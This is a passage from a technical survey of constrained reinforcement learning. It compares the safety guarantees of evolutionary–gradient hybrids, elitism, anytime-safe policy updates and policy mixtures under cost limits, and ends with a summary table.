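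The proof places no restriction on how the method samples its candidates, and Diouane and colleagues already let a critic influence the sampling. Their implementation stretches the search distribution along the last 20 policy gradients, which an actor-critic method supplies. It should also be possible to submit a gradient-trained policy directly as a trial, provided that three conditions hold:

- Its distance from the current policy is at most a fixed multiple of σ. A policy that has taken 10,000 gradient steps will often be too far away, so the method would have to shorten the change.
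- It passes the same tests of return and cost, based on new episodes with the required accuracy.
- The method continues to test evolved trial policies as well.

The evolved trials matter because, on a task like Swimmer, the critic's gradient might never produce an improvement. If the method tested only gradient steps, it would reject each one and reduce σ. If it halved σ after each rejection, σ would fall to about a millionth of its starting value in 20 iterations. Training would then stop at a poor policy without contradicting the theorem, since none of the directions it tried was an improvement. If the method also tests evolved directions and accepts any trial that passes, one good evolved direction is enough to keep the search going.

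The hardest assumption to meet concerns accuracy. To estimate return, Diouane and colleagues suggest averaging at least

(16v / (ε_f²σ⁴)) ln(2 / (1 − p))

episodes, where v is the variance of the return, ε_fσ² is the allowed error and p is the required probability of staying within it. For v = 100, ε_f = 1 and p = 0.9, this comes to about 4,800 episodes at σ = 1 and about 77,000 at σ = 0.5. Hu and colleagues trained for only about 1,000 full episodes in total.

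The condition on cost is stricter still, because every cost estimate has to be within its tolerance with probability 1, which averaging a finite number of random episodes generally cannot achieve. If an infeasible policy passes once by luck and has a higher return than any feasible policy, the method will then reject every feasible replacement. The published algorithm also keeps the old estimate of the current policy's return after a rejection, even though the required accuracy increases as σ falls. An implementation should therefore run the current policy again and, if its cost is too high, revert to an earlier one, although the proof does not cover reverting.

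The method did well in practice, although it did not obviously meet these conditions. On five simulated tasks with ten random seeds each, it slightly exceeded the cost limit at the start but ended with a policy within it. CPO remained well above the limit of 25 on the button-pressing task, with average costs of 61 to 83 across the settings tested.

### Keeping the best feasible actor

Elitism gives a simpler guarantee. Suppose a method stores the feasible actor with the highest return found so far and replaces it only with a feasible actor that has a higher return. If evaluation is exact, the stored actor's return never falls and its cost never exceeds the limit, whether new actors come from mutation, crossover or gradient steps. However, the search may never find a feasible actor to store, and it may stop improving long before it finds the best one.

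Ordinary elitism does not necessarily preserve the best feasible actor. ERL ranks actors by return, so a high-return infeasible actor can displace the best feasible one. ECRL's stochastic ranking can drop the best feasible actor by chance, and CEM-RL keeps no actor from one generation to the next. In Safety-Oriented Search, a copy replaces the learner only if it passes the acceptance test, but PPO then changes the learner's weights.

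The repair requires only a small change in all four methods. The program can store a copy of the best feasible actor outside the population and apply gradient steps only to other copies. The stored actor then remains available even if training makes the other copies worse.

Noise is harder to deal with. Suppose the stored actor has a true cost of 22, the limit is 25 and the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 10. If the method runs one new episode in each generation and discards the actor when that episode's cost is above 25, it has a 38% chance of losing the actor each time. The actor's chance of lasting ten generations is below 1%. Averaging the cost over 100 new episodes per generation raises that chance to almost 99%. Never retesting the actor avoids these losses, but then an infeasible actor with one lucky episode can stay in storage permanently.

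Diouane and colleagues' test is a form of elitism for noisy returns, since it requires an improvement larger than the expected error. A designer could apply a similar margin to cost, for example by storing only actors with a measured cost below 22. This would reject some good actors near the limit but make the stored actor more likely to be feasible.

### Safety of every policy during training

Elitism protects the best policy already found, whereas Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, aim to make every updated policy feasible. Training could then stop at any time and return a safe policy. Their method starts from a feasible policy and chooses each change in weights, Δ, to improve return while satisfying

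αh(J_C − d) + g·Δ + ‖Δ‖²/(2h) ≤ 0,

where g is the gradient of expected cost, h is the step size and α is a constant. The last term allows for the curve in the cost function, which a gradient alone would miss. If the gradient of cost changes at a rate of at most 1/h and αh is below 1, it follows that

J_C(new) − d ≤ (1 − αh)(J_C(old) − d).

One of the experiments used αh = 0.5, which lets each update use up at most half of the remaining margin, so cost never crosses the limit. For example, under a limit of 25, a policy's cost could rise from 20 to at most 22.5 after one update and 23.75 after two.

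This exact result requires the true cost and gradients, but the program has to estimate them from episodes. With enough episodes, each new policy is feasible with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where δ is now the chance of an estimation error. The number of episodes needed grows as the policy approaches the limit, because a smaller error can then push it over. This probability applies only to a single update. To be 95% confident that 1,500 updates all produce feasible policies, a designer would need to limit the chance of failure in each to about 0.003%.

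Mestres and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots that move around five obstacles. The table shows the percentage of policies during training whose estimated cost was within the limit, averaged over five runs. They ran the multiplier method with two starting values of λ.

| Robot | Multiplier, λ starts at 0 | Multiplier, λ starts at 4 | CPO | Anytime method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
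| Moves freely in any direction | 26.68% | 85.37% | 99.88% | 99.96% |
| Has to steer | 2.17% | 83.28% | 99.72% | 99.83% |

Training for the robot that had to steer usually started from an infeasible policy, so this experiment mainly tested recovery. For the first robot, the anytime method used 100 episodes per update, or 150,000 episodes in a full run. When it used only 10 per update, fewer than 0.4% of its policies were infeasible, which suggests that the theoretical requirement is conservative for this task.

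A policy that satisfies the constraint could still hit obstacles. As γ approaches 1, the constraint ensures a collision-free episode with probability at least 1 − βT, where T is the number of steps and β is a design constant. With β = 0.01 and T = 50, this lower bound is only 50%. For the robot that has to steer, β was 0.05, which makes the bound negative, so it provides no guarantee.

A population weakens the guarantee further, because candidates have to be run before selection can compare them. If each of 1,000 candidates has a 1% chance of being infeasible, about ten will be, and the chance that all are feasible is about 0.004%. Accepting only feasible replacements does not change this. Diouane and colleagues' cost test, for example, rejects a bad candidate only after running it, and their curves show the cost of the current policy, not the costs of the candidates.

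To keep the guarantee on a real robot, a hybrid could run the population in a simulator and let only accepted policies control the hardware. These policies would still need a separate safety argument, because the simulator may be inaccurate. For small problems, the safe zones of Uchida and colleagues are an alternative.

A less demanding goal is to bring an infeasible policy closer to the limit with each update. In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) first compute an improved policy that moves towards the feasible set, then train a neural network to imitate it. They report a proof that this class of methods converges to the safe set. Selection could undo this progress by choosing a policy with a larger violation. A hybrid could prevent this by rejecting any replacement that increases the violation, provided it measures violations accurately.

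### Mixing policies instead of choosing one

All the methods so far return a single policy, but the best solution to a CMDP may require randomness. Suppose one policy has a reward of 10 and a cost of 40, and another has a reward of 4 and a cost of 10. With a cost limit of 25, selection has to return the second policy, because the first is infeasible. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between them, its expected reward is (10 + 4)/2 = 7 and its expected cost is (40 + 10)/2 = 25. The mixture is therefore feasible, and its expected reward is 3 higher than the second policy's.

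A Lagrange multiplier can identify this value but cannot produce the mixture by itself. The penalised returns of the two policies are

10 − λ(40 − 25) = 10 − 15λ

4 − λ(10 − 25) = 4 + 15λ.

Both policies score 7 at λ = 0.2. The faster policy scores higher below that value, and the slower one scores higher above it. A method that always picks the higher-scoring policy will switch between them as λ moves around 0.2. Its average cost over time can approach 25, but the policy in use when training stops will have a cost of either 40 or 10.

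Choosing λ is the dual problem, whose optimal value here is 7. The best single feasible policy earns 4, so the duality gap is 3. Allowing mixtures of policies closes the gap. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard explanation, which describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Expected reward and cost are both linear in these frequencies. Any weighted average of two policies' frequencies also belongs to some policy that may choose actions at random, so the achievable frequencies form a convex set.

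This does not hold for the weights of a neural network, so CEM-RL can produce infeasible means. The coin toss leaves both networks unchanged and averages only their results.

A hybrid could add mixing as a final step. Given a population of actors with measured rewards Rᵢ and costs Cᵢ, it would choose probabilities pᵢ to

maximise Σᵢ pᵢRᵢ subject to Σᵢ pᵢCᵢ ≤ d and Σᵢ pᵢ = 1.

Choosing the mixture is a small linear programme, and with one cost limit it always has an optimal solution with at most two actors. For this to work, the population has to include the faster actor, even though that actor is infeasible. A feasibility-first ranking tends to discard such actors, so the algorithm would need to store some of them separately. It should also test the chosen mixture on fresh episodes.

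Mixing is suitable only when the constraint is on average cost. In the example, half the episodes still have a cost of 40, so if every episode has to stay below 25, the slower policy is the right choice.

Fan and colleagues also prove that if every policy with the highest unconstrained reward exceeds the cost limit, the best constrained policy has a cost exactly equal to the limit. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and all policies that choose actions based on the current state. The result applies to a neural network only if the network can represent a policy that earns as much reward as the best one.

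When measured costs are noisy, a policy whose true cost equals the limit will appear infeasible about half the time if the noise is symmetric. Selection by measured feasibility therefore tends to favour policies with lower cost and less reward. The final costs in Diouane and colleagues' experiments were well below the limit. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, average costs were 7.8, 7.1 and 14.1 under limits of 15, 20 and 35. Either the limits did not restrict the best policy, or the search stopped before using all of the allowed cost. The results varied too much between runs to tell which.

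### The guarantees compared

The table lists the condition on which each guarantee depends most, and the change to a hybrid that would come closest to restoring it.

| Guarantee | Main assumption | What breaks it in a hybrid | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO limits cost after one update | The new policy stays close to the old one, which supplied the data | Mutation, crossover, injection and shared data | Check distance and predicted cost before each replacement; the slack remains large |
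| RCPO converges to a feasible policy | The policy adjusts smoothly and much faster than λ, and no local minimum of cost is infeasible | Repeated jumps and data from other actors | End selection, then train the learner on its own data |
| Policy gradients converge despite copying between agents | Copying eventually stops disturbing the policies, which the proof does not establish | Agents can keep copying and changing one another's rewards | End copying after a set round; this still gives no cost guarantee |
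| The constrained cross-entropy search converges | All actors come from the fitted Gaussian | Gradient steps move actors before ranking | Refit only to untrained actors, or end the gradient steps |
| Diouane and colleagues' strategy approaches a feasible policy that the tried directions cannot improve | Estimates become steadily more accurate, and the start is nearly feasible | Gradient steps that are too long or skip the test | Shorten and test them, and keep testing evolved directions |
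| Elitism never loses the best feasible actor | Evaluation is exact | Noise, ranking by return and changes to the stored weights | Store a separate copy and test it over many episodes |
| Every updated policy is feasible | Training starts from a feasible policy and uses small steps and accurate estimates | Selection runs candidates of unknown safety | Run candidates in a simulator and put only accepted policies on hardware |
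| A mixture achieves the best reward within an average cost limit | The agent may choose at random between policies | Selection returns one actor and may discard a useful infeasible one | Store both kinds of actor, calculate the mixture and test it |
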